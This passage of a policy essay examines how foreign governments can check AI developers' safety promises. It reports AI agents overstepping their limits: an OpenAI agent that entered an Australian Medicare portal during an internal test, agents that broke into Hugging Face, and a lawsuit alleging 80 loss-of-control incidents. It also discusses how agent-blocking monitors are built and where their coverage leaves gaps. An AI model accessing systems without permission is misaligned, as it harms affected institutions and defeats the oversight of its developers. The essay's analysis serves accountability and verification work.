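Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They searched for documents each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point only where those documents showed that the company had done what it promised. They did not count leaks or press reports.

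The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. Model weights are the clearest example, since a company has good reason not to publish how it protects them from theft. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero also build few models of their own. A foreign government therefore shouldn't take the 17% as proof that most companies left their models unguarded.

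The result is still discouraging for a government that wants to rely on such promises. More than a year after most companies had signed, a careful search could not establish, for about half of the promises, whether the companies had kept them. The White House had set up no way to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the companies had changed their behavior because of the commitments or were already doing these things. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies report on each one, for example after six months.

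### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise in 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause the development of more dangerous models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version of the policy, in force from February 24, 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

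Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also considered some of the strictest safeguards too hard for one company to achieve alone. These are serious arguments, but competition was foreseeable in 2023. The pledge would have mattered most when a pause would hurt the company, yet Anthropic withdrew it because a pause would do so and might achieve little.

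An affected state could read about the change but had no say in it. The European countries that hosted American missiles in 1987 had more protection, because the United States promised to get their consent before changing inspection rules that affected them. A government that wants to rely on a developer's policy could ask for a similar promise, or at least several months' notice of any change.

The new policy added disclosure but weakened Anthropic's earlier promise. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, has reviewed several of them. A foreign government can learn from these reports how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are. But the reports cannot replace the old pledge, in which Anthropic said what it would do if its models became too dangerous.

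### The 2026 accord and access for outsiders

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document with four commitments. Each company will set up internal controls to monitor its models, create a team to make sure the controls work, use an independent external auditor, and form an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary and only suggests that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time."

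The companies have since agreed to some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they told the administration on December 3 that they would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to put minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by then.

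The accord's dates make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments. In January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. But a company could meet every date with an auditor who examines little, and the four commitments do not require it to publish the findings or show them to another government. An affected state can therefore learn from the accord that there should be checks, but it may not learn the results.

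OpenAI's pledge to admit outside evaluators shows why the wording of a commitment matters. Anthropic had committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations for the work. Some researchers thought the terms fell well short of the pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and one critic said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

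In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program and thinks it plausibly satisfies the accord but does not satisfy Altman's pledge. Both judgments seem right. The accord calls only for an independent auditor, so a fairly narrow program can satisfy it, whereas the pledge of "employee-like access" can be compared with what employees can see. A foreign government should prefer promises that can be checked this way, even though companies will break them more often.

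### The Medicare portal

The Australian case tests disclosure instead of promises. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. On June 19, Australian time, the agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It viewed non-public material such as aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. The portal did not hold individual patients' records, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached any.

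Documents released to parliament in November show most of what happened next, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out day by day. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing past tests and training runs. On September 10, they notified the Australian agency that runs Medicare's systems by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first looked at the message about a day and a half later. They rated the incident low-impact, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it until September 19.

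Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public a few days later and complained about the delay. The company had reported the incident 29 days after recording it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Altman early that September, which was about a week before the email arrived. It is not clear whether Altman knew of the incident at the time.

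ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts." At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave much the same reason but conceded that the response "was not good enough." He said the company had learned that it was better to warn people early with partial information. Wanting to be sure of the facts is a fair reason for a short delay, but any company could also use it to excuse a long one, and an affected state cannot tell from outside whether it is the real reason.

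Once Australia had the notice, it could check part of it. The agency's staff went through their own server logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. Australia was better placed than most third states because half of the evidence was on Australian machines. But officials needed the notice to know where to look. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might not have come to light if OpenAI had not written. Before September 10, Australia could infer nothing from the company's silence, because it did not know there was anything to disclose.

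Australia also can't confirm that it has been told about every incident. OpenAI's agents had reached non-public data on some of at least five federal and state websites. Kwon said the company knew of no incidents in Australia beyond those already public. OpenAI was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of records for such cases, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. No Australian agency could repeat that search, so the government has to trust OpenAI's account of what it found, much as a third state must trust a great power that says there is no second text. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents with its agents, which gives other governments a reason to ask whether any were in their countries.

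The Australian government was not fully open either. On September 18 the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would seek an agreement barring OpenAI from publishing anything about the breach without both sides' consent. In November the government released its review's recommendations but not its findings. A developer that notifies one government in confidence may therefore leave other exposed countries uninformed, and the notified government may prefer to keep them uninformed.

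On November 10 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations. The government plans a regulator that can test models independently and impose "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time. OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty in Australia. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, though the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

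Companies that report incidents promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which seems sensible given the earlier arithmetic of exposure and penalties. Suppose that reporting an incident harms a developer by 5, through fines and embarrassment, and that the affected state has a 10% chance of discovering the incident unaided. The penalty for concealment must then exceed 50 to make reporting the better choice. If the state waives the fine for prompt reports, reducing the harm from reporting to 2, a penalty above 20 is enough.

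### Who asks the questions and who may publish the answers

Australia relied on a company to report its own mistake. The table compares other forms of checking that exist or will soon exist, from the point of view of a state outside the developer's country. The last column gives legal rights, though any government can also read what is published.

| Form of checking | Who chooses the questions? | Who sees the underlying evidence? | Who may publish? | Does a foreign state have a right to it? |
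|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards, the reports that developers issue with new models | Mostly the developer | The developer and any testers it invites | The developer | No |
| Incident reports by outside bodies | The investigators, within limits agreed with the developer | The investigators, as far as the developer lets them | The investigators, on agreed terms | No |
| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | The institute, by agreement with the developer | The institute's staff | The institute, which protects sensitive details | No, and Britain's own access depends largely on agreement |
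| Embedded evaluators | The developer and the evaluator together | The evaluator, apart from what the developer withholds | The evaluator, sometimes only with approval or after redactions | No |
| EU information requests | The European Commission | The Commission, which must keep trade secrets | The Commission, within those limits | Not outside the EU |
| Illinois's safety audits, from 2028 | State law sets their subject | The auditor | Depends on state law | No |

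System cards are the easiest evidence to get and the weakest, because the developer decides what to test and report. They also describe a model at the time of release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier. One of the paper's examples is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The argument also applies to the Medicare agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Even the most thorough report on a public model would not have covered it.

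Outside investigators can explain an incident in more depth than the company's own notice does. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the Hugging Face attack and published their findings. But they started after the damage was done, and they needed OpenAI's records.

The British institute is the closest example of an affected state testing foreign models for itself. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's release. A government without such expertise could ask Britain for its findings, but Britain has reason to be careful, since developers might share less with an institute that passed on their secrets.

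The EU has the strongest legal position of any foreign authority. Its AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and test the model itself if the documents are not enough. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine companies for not complying. It has this power because developers want to sell in Europe, and companies might stay away from a small country that passed the same law. Other countries, such as Brazil and Japan, have no right to what the Commission collects. Illinois's audits will not give a foreign government any right to a developer's files either. Nobody has carried one out yet, so it is unclear how much outsiders will learn from them.

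### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can see more than other evaluators, but their terms vary considerably. Six METR employees have offices at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted text. SecureBio, a biosecurity group with less access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

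Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the case for this arrangement. Some evidence about a model's risks could help criminals or competitors, so evaluators see it in confidence and publish their conclusions. Carnegie and Carson proposed much the same for intelligence about war crimes. But an international tribunal answers to many governments, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

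OpenAI's four evaluators each have a limited task. Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. METR is looking at monitoring and at alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says METR's work centers on OpenAI's largest training run of a certain kind. Goodfire analyzes models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes that group's six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception. An affected state worried about its power grid might find that none of the four was examining that risk, and it would need OpenAI's agreement to have one of them do so.

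OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavorable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview and can limit how much evidence Apollo publishes for its conclusions. A foreign reader may therefore see a firm conclusion but little of the evidence for it.

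In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This may be the most useful term for affected states. If Apollo reports that it asked for certain records and did not get them, outsiders can at least see where the gap is. Without that right, they could not tell a complete investigation from one that the company had steered away from problems.

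Money can weaken an evaluator's independence too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Affected states could pay for an evaluator themselves, alone or jointly, but the developer would still have to give it access.

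Courts in the developer's own country may reveal more than any of these arrangements. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI may contest this, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would not volunteer, and foreign governments could read whatever the court made public.

### A promise about one safeguard

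Suppose a developer tells a foreign government that it will deploy its next model only with a monitor that stops the model's agents from entering outside computer systems without permission. The government has no inspectors at the company and few technical staff of its own.

An affected state should begin by getting the developer to write the promise as a verifiable claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that all embedded evaluations work this way, with evaluators trying to confirm or refute specific safety claims and reporting publicly. The word "deploy" needs the most careful definition. If it means release to customers, the promise would not have covered the agent in the Medicare case. The definition should include every use in which the model can reach the internet, even in training and internal tests. The claim should also specify which version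 of the monitor the developer will use, how often it may fail and who can switch it off.

Before release, the government should ask for:

- The written claim, with a promise of notice before the developer changes it.
- An outside evaluator's report on how many forbidden attempts the monitor faced in testing and how many it missed. The evaluator should also list what it asked to see and could not.
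- Confirmation that the evaluator tested the same model and monitor that the developer will use. A confidential test on protected hardware could supply this.
- A list of all the settings in which the model can reach the internet, with the share of its activity that the monitor covers in each.

The last item is easy to forget. Suppose agents make 1,000 forbidden attempts, and the monitor covers 98% of their activity and stops 99% of the attempts it covers. It will fail to stop about 10 of the 980 attempts it covers, and another 20 will happen where it is not running. Two-thirds of the failures would then come from gaps in coverage, which a test of the monitor alone would not reveal.

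During use, the evidence should arrive on a schedule, so that a missing report is itself a warning:

- A monthly count of attempts that the monitor stopped and of any that staff discovered later. In a month with none, an official of the company should sign a statement that there were none.
- Immediate notice if anyone switches off or weakens the monitor, or replaces the model.
- A random check of the developer's logs by the evaluator, to confirm that the monitor was running when the developer said it was.
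- A way to recognize the developer's agents in the government's own server logs, such as a list of the network addresses they use. This is the one check the government can make without the company's further help, although it would miss an agent that used a different address.

After an incident, the government should ask for:

- A first notice within a fixed time of discovery, such as 72 hours, even if the facts are incomplete. It should go to a named office that someone staffs at all hours.
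- The records of what the agent did on the government's systems, which its staff can compare with their own logs.
- The monitor's records for the same period, to show whether it was off, did not cover the activity, or saw the attempt and failed to stop it.
- The date on which the developer first learned of the incident, and an explanation of any delay.
- An account of how the developer searched for similar incidents, with an outside evaluator's opinion on whether the search was good enough to find them.

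The developer will probably refuse some of this, and the government should consider what an honest company would lose by agreeing. Such a company may have good reason to withhold full logs, which can contain customers' data, or details of the monitor that would help an attacker get around it. It would have much less reason to withhold the date it discovered an incident or whether the monitor was running.
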